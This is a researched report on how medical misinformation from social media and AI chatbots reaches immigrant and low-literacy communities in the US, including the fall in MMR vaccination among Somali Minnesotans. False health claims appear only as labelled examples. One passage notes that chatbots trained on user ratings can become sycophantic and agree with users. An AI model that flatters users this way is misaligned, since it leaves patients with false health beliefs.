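# Medical misinformation from social media and AI chatbots: its spread in immigrant and low-literacy communities and its effect on prescribing

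## What is medical misinformation, and where do people meet it?

Medical misinformation is any health claim that is false or misleading by the best evidence available at the time, whatever the speaker's intent. People have long heard or read such claims in conversation, print and advertisements, and they now also meet them in social media feeds, family messaging groups and AI chatbot answers. Some people change their treatment as a result. Doctors and public health researchers worry especially about immigrants and people who find health information hard to understand. It is unclear how far the evidence supports that worry, because most of the research covers the general population.

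### Terms

A man who forwards a voice message claiming that cinnamon tea can replace diabetes tablets is spreading misinformation, even if he believes it. Disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who knows it is false, such as a seller who advertises capsules of rice flour as a cure for cancer. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but much less for the patient. The same claim can be spread both ways, as when a buyer's cousin forwards the seller's advertisement in good faith. A post can also mislead without stating anything false. For example, it may accurately list deaths in the week after vaccination but leave out how many people of the same age die in any week.

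Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information. For example, a person uses it to read "two tablets every eight hours" on a box and work out how many to pack for a four-day trip. It differs from schooling and from command of English, so an accountant may misunderstand a cancer risk, and a grandmother who speaks only Somali may manage her insulin well.

Researchers measure health literacy in several ways, and the choice affects who counts as having low health literacy. In the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine, patients read 66 medical words aloud and the tester scores their pronunciation. In the Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults, they fill in missing words in medical passages and answer questions about numbers on labels and appointment slips. The Newest Vital Sign consists of six questions about the nutrition label on a tub of ice cream.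 Large surveys often ask only how confident people feel filling out medical forms by themselves, which measures confidence more than skill. Any of these measures, given in English to someone who speaks little English, will partly measure their English. Translation does not always solve this. Spanish spelling follows sound so closely that people can pronounce words they do not understand, so researchers built a separate Spanish test that also checks meaning.

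By the usual US census measure, people have limited English proficiency if they speak English less than "very well". A Korean shopkeeper who serves customers in English all day but reports on the census form that she speaks it "well" falls into this group. The group included about 28.5 million people in 2024, according to the *Immigrant Health* page of KFF, a US health policy research organisation. The National Cancer Institute's *HINTS 7 Methodology Report* (2025) explains that a whole household counts as "limited English-speaking" only if nobody aged 14 or over speaks English very well or speaks only English. A family with a fluent 14-year-old is therefore not counted, even if the parents rely on that child to read every prescription.

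Adherence means taking a medicine as agreed with the prescriber. For example, a patient and her doctor agree on one blood pressure tablet each morning, and she takes it. Intentional non-adherence is deciding to skip, reduce or stop a medicine, as she would if she gave up the tablets after watching a video about kidney damage. Non-adherence is unintentional if she forgets the tablets on holiday or misreads the label. False claims most directly affect the decision to stop a medicine.

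### Who decides that a claim is false

No single body decides what counts as medical misinformation, and the evidence changes. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that reviews preventive care, recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties at raised risk of heart disease. In 2022 it dropped that general recommendation and advised people aged 60 and over not to start aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Telling every 70-year-old to start aspirin today is therefore misinformation, though a doctor who recommended it to a suitable patient in 2017 was not spreading any.

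Readers find it harder to judge a claim when official bodies disagree. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical societies rejected the change, and the evidence supports them. For example, Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children and reported in 2019 that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who had not. A reader who sided with the CDC because it is a government agency would be going against this evidence.

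The standard in this report is therefore the evidence for a claim, not the speaker's position. Systematic reviews, large trials and large cohort studies carry the most weight. Guidelines from medical societies and agencies count for as much as the evidence they present. When competent bodies weigh the benefits and harms in the same studies differently, that is disagreement, not misinformation. For instance, the task force recommends a mammogram every two years from the age of 40, while the American Cancer Society recommends yearly screening from 45 and leaves the earlier years to the woman's choice. Applying this standard takes judgment, and a patient with a phone cannot easily do it. But a platform's decision to remove a post or leave it up is no substitute. KFF's *Health Information and Trust* pages note that competing ideas of censorship and free speech now affect how platforms moderate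 health claims.

### How a feed chooses posts and a chatbot produces an answer

A social media company's ranking software starts with a pool of recent posts, some from accounts the user follows and many from strangers. It estimates how likely the user is to watch each post to the end, comment or share, based on what the user and similar people did before, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Accuracy affects the order only if the company builds it into the score, and a JAMA news release, in Scimex's *People don't trust health information on social media*, describes platforms as "optimized for engagement over accuracy". A chatbot uses a language model, an AI system that learns from very large collections of writing to produce text. The model calculates which short piece of text is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the step until the answer is complete, which does not guarantee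 that the answer is true. Many chatbots first run a web search and add the results to the text the model works from, but the answer can still be false. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and because people often prefer to hear that they are right, this can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

### How many people use them for health

In a poll from February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used AI tools for health information or advice in the past year (29% for physical health and 16% for mental health). Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). The 32% probably understates exposure, since many search engines now place an AI-written summary above the results. In a second KFF (2026) poll, from May, 29% of adults said they turned to chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from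 about 17% in June 2024, and 31% said they turned to social media.

In the May poll, monthly use of social media for health was most common among Hispanic adults (42%), people with incomes of $40,000 or less (40%), adults under 30 (40%) and Black adults (39%). Use of chatbots for health varied much less, at around three in ten across income and education groups, though Hispanic adults again used them more than White adults did. In the March poll, use of AI for physical health did not differ by ethnicity or insurance, but 30% of uninsured adults had used it for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults.

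Other pollsters get different totals because they ask different questions. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 36% of adults got health information from social media at least "sometimes" and 22% got it from chatbots. Kikuchi and Lieb's *Americans’ use of social media for health information differs by race* (2026) puts Pew's social media figure at 49% for Hispanic adults, 47% for Asian adults, 45% for Black adults and 30% for White adults. Only 7% of those who got health information from social media rated it highly accurate, compared with 18% of those who got it from chatbots.

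Some US adults make health decisions based on social media. The most recent national figure comes from *Use of Social Media for Health Information Among US Adults* (Pedroso, Dhingra and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in the medical journal JAMA. According to HealthDay's *Most US Adults Report Health-Related Engagement With Social Media* (2026), 87.8% of adults used social media, and 21.6% of those users, or about 19% of all adults, said they had made health decisions based on it. Rohan Khera, one of the researchers, called this finding the biggest surprise of the study in NBC Palm Springs' *More Americans Turn to Social Media and AI for Health Answers* (2026).

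The figure comes from a postal and online survey that the National Cancer Institute ran between March and September 2024, with a response rate of 27.3%, so the data are already two years old. It is probably based on the item "I use information from social media to make decisions about my health," which also appears in *Engagement With and Use of Health Information on Social Media*, a study of Latino adults. That study counted "somewhat agree" as a yes. The item also doesn't distinguish between choosing a new sunscreen and stopping a heart medicine.

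epocrates' *Patients distrust social media health info, but act on it anyway* (2026) makes much of another result, that 77.7% of users believed health information on social media was false or misleading. The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. In the study of Latino adults the question was how much of the information people thought false, and a person can distrust most of a feed while trusting the one post he or she acts on.

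Hispanic users were more likely than others to report such decisions. *Racial and Demographic Disparities in Susceptibility to Health Misinformation on Social Media*, an earlier national analysis, found the same pattern. Compared with White adults, the odds of making health decisions from social media were 1.64 times as high for Hispanic adults and 2.19 times as high for Asian adults. The odds also fell as income rose. The two analyses conflict on age. epocrates reports that users aged 65 and over were more likely to act on what they saw, while the earlier analysis found that adults under 35 were. Neither age pattern is a sound basis for a campaign until someone explains the difference.

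### Why people turn to them

Wanting quick information is the most common reason people give for using AI for health. In March, 65% of users told KFF it was a major reason, while 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider and 36% felt more comfortable searching in private. Fewer users cited cost or access, but these reasons were much more common among poorer and younger users. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19% of all users and 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Having no regular provider, or being unable to get an appointment, was a major reason for 18% of all users and 38% of those under 30.

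A Gallup survey from late 2025 found the same income pattern, with a larger gap. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that 32% of recent users earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, against 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Recent users also faced obstacles other than money. 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past, and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

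Most people use chatbots in addition to seeing a doctor, but *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 14% of recent users skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which looks too high. According to West Health, about 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is roughly 9 million.

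Social media connects people with other patients, which a chatbot cannot do. In KFF's May poll, 36% of those who used social media for health said a major reason was to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences. Another 17% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not afford to see one. That share was 32% among the uninsured, 29% among Hispanic adults and 23% among Black adults, compared with 12% among White adults. Among people who get health information from influencers, Kikuchi and Lieb found that more than half of Hispanic, Black and Asian adults did so partly to learn about things they did not want to ask their doctor, compared with 41% of White adults.

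Immigrants may have a further reason to stay away from clinics. In a 2025 KFF survey, 51% of immigrant adults, and 78% of those who were probably undocumented, worried that health care providers would share information about immigration status with enforcement officials. Some of them may look for medical advice on their phones instead, but this is an inference, because the survey result covers fear of disclosure and not where people go for advice.

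### Whom the surveys reached

Hispanic and Asian adults are imperfect stand-ins for immigrants, because many are US-born and speak English at home. The interview languages also limit what the surveys can show about immigrants. Only one of the large surveys considered here was entirely in English, a state-by-state study of health care experiences described in West Health-Gallup's *Methodology*. The separate survey on AI drew on Gallup's standing panel, for which Gallup recruits both English and Spanish speakers.

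| Survey | Fieldwork | Adults | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, AI and health | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,343 | English; 75 interviews in Spanish |
| KFF, social media and AI | May 2026 | 2,480 | English; 73 interviews in Spanish |
| Pew Research Center | Oct 2025 | 5,111 | Figures for Asian adults cover English speakers only |
| National Cancer Institute, data for the JAMA letter | Mar–Sep 2024 | 7,278 | English or Spanish |
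| West Health, AI and health | Oct–Dec 2025 | 5,660 | Panel includes English and Spanish speakers |
| West Health-Gallup, state survey | Jun–Jul 2025 | 19,535 | English only |

Neither KFF poll gives results by language or immigration status. Each included only about 75 interviews in Spanish, too few to do so reliably, because a percentage from a sample that small has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. KFF's survey of immigrants with The New York Times had better coverage. It reached 1,805 people and, according to SSRS's *The experiences of immigrants during the first year*, offered them a choice of six languages.

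Pew's questions also leave a gap because they gave Facebook, X and Instagram as examples of social media, but not WhatsApp, a private messaging service. An older KFF poll found that Spanish-speaking adults were much more likely to use WhatsApp than Hispanic adults who mainly speak English. Someone who gets health advice from a family WhatsApp group may not think of it as social media, and may truthfully answer "never".

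## How do false medical claims spread in immigrant communities?

False medical claims reach immigrants through the same social media feeds other people use, as well as translated posts, private messaging groups, relatives abroad and conversation. Researchers can follow a claim while it is public, but they usually lose track of it once someone forwards it to a family group on WhatsApp or the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The effect sometimes appears later in health records. In Minnesota, measles vaccination among Somali children fell by more than half as a claim about autism spread among their parents.

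### The route of one claim

On 9 February 2021 Joseph Mercola, an osteopathic physician in Florida who sells dietary supplements, published an article falsely claiming that COVID-19 vaccines alter people's genetic code. The messenger RNA in these vaccines stays outside the cell nucleus, where the DNA is, and the cell soon breaks it down. Sheera Frenkel traced the article's spread for The New York Times that July. Within hours of publication, people had translated it into Spanish and Polish, and dozens of blogs had picked it up. It reached about 400,000 people on Facebook.

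Nobody has recorded where this article went after that, but one plausible route starts with a Spanish-speaking YouTuber reading the translation aloud. A viewer cuts out the most alarming minute and posts it on TikTok. A woman in Guadalajara sends the clip to her sister in Chicago, who forwards it to her church's WhatsApp group. A member of the group mentions it to a neighbour who has no smartphone. The neighbour learns that a friend from church is worried about the vaccine, but not who wrote the claim, when they wrote it, or that it was linked to a shop selling supplements.

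Profit is a motive mainly at the start of this route. A seller can translate an article cheaply, and each new language brings potential customers, including buyers for the remedies that some companies market to immigrants. The sister in Chicago earns nothing from the clip and forwards it to protect people.

### Private groups and trusted senders

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipients' phones can decode them. The company therefore cannot scan a family group for false claims, and a fact-checker learns of a message only if a group member passes it on, for example to a tip line. WhatsApp has tried to slow forwarding instead. Since 2019 a user can forward a message to at most five chats at once, and since 2020 a message that has already gone through a chain of five or more forwards can go to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp reported that the 2020 limit cut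 the number of these highly forwarded messages by 70%, but it could not say how many of them were false, and anyone can get around the limit by copying the text into a new message.

WeChat does not use end-to-end encryption, so its owner, Tencent, can read users' messages, but outside fact-checkers still cannot see what is posted in private groups.

Some researchers join WhatsApp groups whose invitation links are public. Kiran Garimella and Dean Eckles did this with political groups in India and reported in 2020 that about 13% of the images shared there were misinformation. This method misses family groups, which do not publish invitation links, and findings from Indian political groups are a poor guide to what a Mexican or Vietnamese family in the United States shares about diabetes.

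An experiment in Brazil gives better evidence of WhatsApp's own effect. Before the 2022 presidential election, Tiago Ventura and colleagues asked some users to avoid photos, videos and audio on WhatsApp for three weeks. These users saw fewer false rumours than the comparison group, but they were not measurably better at telling true stories from false ones. The rumours were political, and a medical claim repeated for years by relatives might have a different effect.

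Who sends a message also affects whether people believe it. In an experiment published in 2017 by the American Press Institute and the AP-NORC Center, 1,489 US adults saw a health article in a mock Facebook post shared by a celebrity or other public figure. Participants trusted the article more when it came from an invented website and was shared by someone they trusted than when it came from the Associated Press and was shared by someone they distrusted. A mother, or a brother who is a pharmacist in Manila, would probably influence readers at least as much, but the experiment did not test relatives, either in the US or abroad.

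Information from relatives abroad can also be true in their country but not in the recipient's. An aunt may accurately report that her clinic has withdrawn a batch of contaminated cough syrup, and her nephew in Houston may then throw away a safe bottle of a different brand. If he tells his friends that the syrup in Houston is poisonous, he turns her accurate report into a false claim.

### Moderation and reliable pages outside English

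Companies that run public platforms use software to flag suspect posts, and employees or outside fact-checkers to judge them. Both need to work in the language of the post. Software trained mainly on English will miss many false claims in Somali, and a company with few Somali-speaking reviewers will be slow to catch them.

The clearest figures on how warning labels differ by language date from April 2020, when the campaign group Avaaz examined 104 pieces of coronavirus misinformation on Facebook in six languages. Fact-checkers had already rated all of them false or misleading, but Facebook had put no warning label on 70% of the Spanish items, compared with 29% of the English ones. Avaaz chose the items itself and the sample included few in each language, so these percentages can't establish how often Facebook failed to label misinformation overall.

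Deleting or labelling a false post helps less if readers cannot find accurate information instead. Someone who searches in English for a link between vaccines and autism gets many accurate pages alongside false ones. In a language with little online medical writing, a single popular video may make up most of the search results. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd call such gaps "data voids". Somali and Haitian Creole plausibly have these gaps, but this is an inference, because Golebiewski and boyd did not measure health searches by immigrants.

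Immigrants report trouble finding information. *Communities conquering COVID-19* (Buyuktur, Cross and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 24 Black and 16 Latino residents of four Michigan counties between December 2020 and June 2021. Participants named a lack of information and language support among the reasons the pandemic had hit their communities so hard. Most had attended at least some college, so people with less schooling may have had more difficulty. The interviews cannot show how much false information took the place of good information.

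The US government has since weakened its commitment to providing information in other languages. In March 2025 President Donald Trump made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 that required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English proficiency. Agencies may still publish in other languages. It is unclear how many health pages have disappeared as a result, or whether false ones now rank higher in searches.

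### What platforms have changed since January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, and the programme ended there that April. Under the old system a fact-checker could rate a post false, and Facebook would then label the post and show it to fewer people. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. A note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, and it does not reduce the number of people who see the post.

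At first, Meta accepted notes in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. These languages cover many immigrants, but not those who read Somali, Arabic or Haitian Creole. Even in an accepted language, a note can pass only if there are enough active volunteers with differing views.

X, formerly Twitter, has used such notes for longer, and by early 2025 it was publishing a larger share of its Spanish notes than of its English ones. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed 1.76 million notes written between 2021 and early 2025 and found that more than 90% were never published. The share of English notes published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the share of Spanish notes published rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. These figures do not measure how many false Spanish posts received a note at all.

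YouTube has also loosened its rules. It retired its last separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024, and in September 2025 its parent company told Congress that YouTube would let some banned creators return, including people removed for repeatedly breaking those rules. TikTok introduced its own volunteer notes, called Footnotes, in the United States in July 2025 but kept its fact-checkers.

These changes don't apply directly to private messages, but they could still affect what people share there. Much of what families forward begins as a public post, and people can keep taking new clips from a video that stays up. Nobody has yet published a before-and-after count of false health posts in the main immigrant languages, so the size of any effect is unknown.

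### Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese speakers

Researchers have studied Spanish speakers most, but even for them the evidence is patchy. Marisa Abrajano and colleagues surveyed Latino adults in the United States and reported in 2024 that those who relied on Spanish-language social media for news were 11 to 20 percentage points more likely to believe false political stories than those who relied on English-language social media. The stories were political, so the result may not apply to medical claims. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how long they have lived in the country, but both were Latino, so ethnicity alone cannot explain the gap.

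A small Californian survey gives an idea of which apps people use for health information. In *A Mixed Methods Exploration of Social Media Use for Health Information*, Matangi, Joachim-Celestin and colleagues (2025) recruited 256 adults in San Bernardino County, 50 of whom answered in Spanish. In a subgroup of 130, 44% used WhatsApp, compared with 75% for Instagram, 69% for Facebook and 66% for TikTok. These figures are not estimates for the county, because the researchers recruited partly through social media and 86% of the participants were women. They did not check whether the health information people saw was true.

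Censorship on WeChat can also keep accurate information from Chinese speakers who use it. Between 1 January and 15 February 2020, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent text from news articles through a test group chat with accounts registered in mainland China and Canada. WeChat blocked 516 keyword combinations related to the coronavirus, including some that appeared in neutral or factual statements about the outbreak. The filter applies to accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, and many emigrants opened their accounts before they left. They may therefore receive rumours about cures from relatives in China but miss accurate news about the outbreak. The Citizen Lab did not count the false claims that got through.

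Research on Vietnamese speakers is mostly qualitative. In work published in 2023, Sarah Nguyễn, Rachel Moran and colleagues examined how Vietnamese American families deal with false information. Memories of war and migration influence which sources older relatives trust, and a grandchild who disagrees may lack the Vietnamese to explain why. The work focused on politics, but the language problem would be at least as serious in medicine, because a grandchild who speaks everyday Vietnamese may not know the words for "blood clot" or "placebo".

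The three communities cannot be ranked from these studies, because one looked at belief, another at censorship and the third at family life. The studies suggest that translating a single Spanish-language campaign into Chinese and Vietnamese would miss many of the differences between the communities. For example, a correction on Facebook will not reach a WeChat group, and a text written for a grandmother may need another version for the grandchild who has to explain it to her.

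### The autism claim among Somali Minnesotans

The Somali community in Minnesota offers the best evidence that a false claim can change medical decisions across an immigrant group. The claim there spread early on mostly through television, meetings and conversation rather than messaging apps.

Children of Somali descent in Minnesota were once more likely than other children to get the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Among children born in 2004, 92% of those of Somali descent had received it by age two, compared with 88% of others, according to *Measles in Minnesota* (Ehresmann, 2019), a state health department presentation. In 2008 local television reported that Somali parents were worried about how many of their children were in special education. One parent blamed vaccines, and anti-vaccine groups then approached the community.

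Andrew Wakefield, the British former doctor whose fraudulent research linked the MMR vaccine to autism, held at least two meetings with Somali groups in 2010 and 2011, according to *Measles outbreak in Somali American community follows anti-vaccine talks*, a BMJ news report. Asli Ashkir of the state health department told WBGO (2017) that Somali had no word for autism and that parents struggled to understand what was happening to their children. Blaming the vaccine gave them an explanation when doctors had none.

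The parents had reason to worry about autism, though they were wrong to blame the vaccine. In 2013, University of Minnesota researchers estimated that about 1 in 32 Somali children in Minneapolis had autism, compared with 1 in 36 White children. The difference was too small to rule out chance, but Somali children with autism were more likely to have an intellectual disability. Ehresmann notes that studies of autism in Somali children added to the fear of the vaccine.

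MMR vaccination then fell among Minnesota children of Somali descent. Of those born in 2014, only 42% had received the vaccine by the age of two, compared with 89% of other Minnesota children. In Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, the rate for children of Somali descent was 35.6%, according to *Measles Outbreak*, a CDC report by Hall, Banerjee and colleagues. The decline there began with children born in 2008.

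The autism claim was probably the main cause of this fall. The decline started when the claim became prominent, and vaccination among other children in the state hardly changed, so a general shortage of vaccine or doctors is an unlikely explanation. Somali parents were also much more likely to believe the claim. In a 2014 survey in Minneapolis, described by VOA Learning English, 35% of them thought the MMR vaccine caused autism, compared with 8% of other parents. Nobody can work out how much Wakefield's visits contributed, because the decline had begun before his first known meeting and no one recorded which parents attended or what they did afterwards.

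A measles outbreak began in 2011, after a 30-month-old child caught the disease on a visit to Kenya. *An Outbreak of Measles in an Undervaccinated Community* (Gahr, DeVries and colleagues, 2014) reports 21 cases, with 14 patients hospitalized. Nine of the unvaccinated patients were old enough for the vaccine, and seven of those nine had not received it because of safety concerns.

A larger outbreak began in April 2017, when measles spread among unvaccinated children at a child care centre. Investigators never found the source. When the outbreak ended that August, the Minnesota Department of Health reported 79 cases, 64 of them in the Somali community (*Health officials declare end of measles outbreak*, 2017). It later lowered the total to 75. By Ehresmann's revised figures, 61 of those patients were of Somali descent, 68 were unvaccinated and 21 went to hospital. Hall and colleagues recorded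 no deaths up to the end of May. Known costs came to $2.3 million. Even during the outbreak, on 30 April, the anti-vaccine activist Mark Blaxill spoke to about 90 parents.

Hall and colleagues explain that the Somali community prefers spoken information, so state health officials also used Somali radio and television, along with telephone lines on which about 500 people at a time could listen to a health professional. Weekly MMR doses in Minnesota rose from 2,700 before the outbreak to 9,964 by the second week of May. Afterwards, Somali staff at the health department telephoned 300 families who had previously delayed the vaccine. Most of those who had since accepted it said they did so because they feared measles, so they may still have believed the claim about autism.

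In the table below, yearly totals through 2025 come from the Minnesota Department of Health's *Measles Disease Statistics*, and the 2026 total comes from MPR News' *Minnesota measles cases rise to 245; most still located in Todd County* (2026).

| Year | Cases in Minnesota | Who or where |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 26 | 21 in one outbreak, including 8 people of Somali descent |
| 2017 | 75 | 61 people of Somali descent |
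| 2022 | 22 | 14 unvaccinated children infected abroad |
| 2024 | 70 | Main outbreak largely among unvaccinated Somali children, as of late August |
| 2025 | 26 | 7 people infected abroad |
| 2026, to 3 December | 245 | 211 in Todd County |

Vaccination among Somali children fell further after 2017. Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news outlet, reports that 24% of those born in 2021 had received the MMR vaccine by their second birthday. McDill (2025), in *New study finds significant disparities by ethnicity and race in measles vaccination*, reports a figure of 31% from a University of Minnesota study. Health officials generally recommend at least 95% coverage to prevent outbreaks.

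The autism claim is now one of several causes of low vaccination. Sahan Journal also blames a drop in routine check-ups during the pandemic. The Daily Pioneer's *Fear among Somali community compounds public health woe* reports that in 2026, with federal immigration agents active in Minneapolis, many residents were afraid to leave home and vaccination campaigners lost much of their recent progress. Because parents who believe the vaccine is safe may still miss appointments, low vaccination in 2026 is weaker evidence of misinformation than the fall between 2008 and 2014.

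The large outbreak of 2026 has centred on Todd County, a rural area in central Minnesota. *In Todd County, vaccine skepticism fuels measles surge* (MPR News, 2026) reports that 61% of children born there in 2023 had received at least one MMR dose, compared with 81% statewide. One couple in the town of Bertha stopped vaccinating after their second child broke out in hives, and said that COVID had made it hard to trust officials. In *Minnesota measles cases spike as outbreak in Todd County grows* (MPR News, 2026), Jayne Griffith, an epidemiologist at the state health department, said that false claims from top federal officials had contributed to distrust of vaccines. Parents can evidently reject the vaccine even when they speak English and have access to thousands of accurate pages.

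### Are immigrants more exposed than other people?

No study has directly measured how false medical claims spread in immigrant communities. Doing so would require recording what immigrants and other people saw, in every language and app they use, and judging whether each claim was true.

Nir Grinberg and colleagues linked 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records and estimated what political news appeared in their feeds during the 2016 election. They found that 1% of the users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources. If exposure to false health claims follows the same pattern, an average for all immigrants would hide a small number of people who see a great deal of misinformation. But the study could not include immigrants without citizenship, because they cannot register to vote in federal elections.

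Surveys offer only indirect evidence of how much false medical information immigrants see. KFF and Pew found that Hispanic adults use social media for health information more than White adults do, but heavier use does not prove that more of what they see is false. Someone who speaks little English may see more unlabelled posts in Spanish but also miss most of the false claims that circulate in English. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that immigrants who depend on languages other than English have had less protection once a false claim reaches them.

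The largest gap in the research is how many false claims circulate in private groups. Researchers cannot measure this from the messages people send to fact-checkers, because people mostly send claims they already doubt. A claim that everyone in the group accepts may never reach a fact-checker.

A trial in Chicago should provide better data on Spanish speakers. Royan, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2026), in *A Stepped-Wedge Social Media Training Intervention for Community Health Workers*, plan to ask Spanish-speaking community health workers which vaccine claims they often encounter, and to survey people in their online networks. The researchers will also collect posts and reactions from platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Where an app does not allow them to export this data, they will rely on participants' reports or on permission to enter a group.

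## Does low health literacy make people more likely to believe and act on false claims?

In surveys and experiments, people with low health literacy are somewhat worse at telling true health claims from false ones. It is much less certain that this makes them take their medicines less reliably, and two studies of Hispanic adults with diabetes found no clear link between health literacy and adherence. The best-documented harm of low health literacy is that parents misunderstand instructions and give a child the wrong dose, which can happen even if they have heard no false claims.

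### Four problems that look alike

Low health literacy, limited English, little schooling and low trust in medicine often occur together, but they cause different mistakes. Teresa, an invented patient, is a 60-year-old woman from El Salvador whose doctor has prescribed metformin, a diabetes tablet, once a day. She has seen a video falsely claiming that the drug destroys the kidneys.

If Teresa's only difficulty is English, she may read "once" on a medicine label as eleven, which is what the word means in Spanish. A Spanish label would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't be enough if she left school at age eight and reads very little. She would then have to rely on what she remembers from the pharmacy counter, and might mix up her tablets with her husband's.

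Suppose instead that she is a retired lawyer with fluent English but low health literacy. She reads in the leaflet that people with severe kidney disease should not take metformin, and wrongly concludes that the drug causes kidney disease, which seems to confirm the video. If her problem is distrust rather than low health literacy, she may understand the leaflet and still stop taking the tablets because she thinks the doctor earns money from the prescription.

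Harm from the video comes from the misread warning or the distrust. The English label and the forgotten instructions would cause trouble even if she had never seen the video.

Health literacy and schooling can have opposite associations with medication errors. *Association Between Patient Race/Ethnicity, Health Literacy, Socio-Economic Status* (Suen, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 studies of these errors, including one of 471 heart patients leaving hospital in Nashville. In that study, patients with higher health literacy were less likely to misunderstand their instructions, but each additional four years of education was associated with 29% higher odds of an error of commission (doing something wrong rather than leaving something out).

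### Literacy and belief in false claims

*Why do people believe health misinformation and who is at risk?* (Nan, Wang and Thier, 2022) reviewed 61 studies and concluded that older and more educated people are less susceptible to health misinformation and that members of racial minorities are more susceptible. The evidence on Latinos is more limited than this suggests. *Engagement With and Use of Health Information on Social Media* notes that none of the reviewed studies reporting greater susceptibility among Latinos focused on that group.

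In *Who Is Susceptible to Online Health Misinformation?*, Scherer, McPhetres and colleagues surveyed 923 US adults, showing them 24 real Facebook and Twitter posts about statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), cancer treatment and the HPV vaccine. Half of the posts were false, including one claiming that red yeast rice lowers cholesterol as well as a statin does. Participants rated each post from "completely false" to "completely true".

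People who believed false posts on one topic tended to believe them on the others, with correlations of about 0.7. Health literacy, education and trust in the health care system each predicted belief after the researchers accounted for the others. The effects were small. A person one standard deviation higher in health literacy rated the false statin posts 0.14 standard deviations less accurate, or less than a tenth of a point on the four-point scale. A favourable attitude to alternative medicine predicted belief more strongly, at about 0.25 standard deviations.

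Scherer and colleagues surveyed only English speakers aged 40 to 80, so their results may not apply to people with limited English. They also measured health literacy with two self-report questions, and a skills test might show a larger effect.

Lowry, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Making decisions about health information on social media*, measured health literacy with a skills test, using four questions from the Newest Vital Sign. They gave online participants 60 short statements about vaccines, alcohol and smoking, and asked them to click "true" or "false". One group of 146 saw the statements as plain text, and another group of 162 saw them laid out as tweets. People with adequate scores were more accurate than those with inadequate scores, by 3.1 percentage points on plain text and 7.7 points on tweets.

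The weaker scorers clicked "true" less often than the others and so rejected more of the accurate statements, which gullibility alone would not explain. Lowry and colleagues, who based the statements on CDC material, suggest that distrust of public health institutions may be the reason. The time limit may also have mattered, because participants had 2.5 seconds to read each statement and eight more to answer, which is hard on slow readers.

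High health literacy does not protect people from every kind of false belief. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* (Alabri, 2026) describes a survey of 1,488 Japanese adults in which health literacy reduced belief in false claims about COVID-19 and vaccination but had no direct effect on belief in conspiracies. People who are unsure of their ability to judge health information may also be safer than those who are certain. In *Susceptibility to Breast Cancer Misinformation Among Chinese Patients*, women who were unsure whether they could find helpful health resources online were less likely to score badly on a test of breast cancer claims.

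### From belief to action

Scherer and colleagues asked people whether each post would influence a decision, such as whether to take a statin. People with lower health literacy were slightly more likely to say yes, but the researchers did not check whether they later acted on the posts.

Even the effect of a false claim on belief is modest on average. Alabri cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which exposure to misinformation raised false belief by 0.28 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the claim would believe it more strongly than about 61% of those who did not.

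The link with behaviour appears even weaker. A Greek survey, *Online Health Misinformation Susceptibility Increases Health Risk Behaviors and Vaccine Hesitancy*, found correlations of only 0.12 to 0.20 between susceptibility to misinformation and poorer health habits or vaccine hesitancy. These correlations cannot show which came first, so they do not establish the increase claimed in the title.

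### How Latino users judge their own feeds

In the National Cancer Institute's 2022 survey, 28.9% of Latino social media users thought that little or none of the health information they saw there was false or misleading, compared with 13.6% of non-Latino White users. *Perceptions of health misinformation on social media* (Singh and Langford, 2026) reports almost the same gap in the 2024 survey. After adjustment for age, education, income and other differences, Hispanic respondents' odds of reporting that they saw at least some misinformation were about half those of White respondents. Black respondents gave similar answers.

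People who perceive little misinformation on social media seem to rely more on what they read there. *Engagement With and Use of Health Information on Social Media* reports that their odds of using social media for health decisions were 6.3 times those of people who perceived a lot. Latino users were more likely than White users to make such decisions (22.8% against 13.7%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for perceived misinformation, age, education and other factors.

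These answers cannot show how much misinformation respondents saw, because nobody recorded their feeds. Latino users who answer "a little" may fail to recognise false posts, may see few of them because they follow reliable sources such as clinics and nurses, or may count only outright lies as "misleading".

In *Racial and Demographic Disparities in Susceptibility to Health Misinformation on Social Media*, researchers interpreted answers to the same survey question in opposite ways. When Hispanic and Black respondents reported less misinformation, the researchers took this as a sign that they may be more susceptible to it, but they attributed richer respondents' higher reports to greater exposure. Both interpretations could be true, but the survey question cannot establish either.

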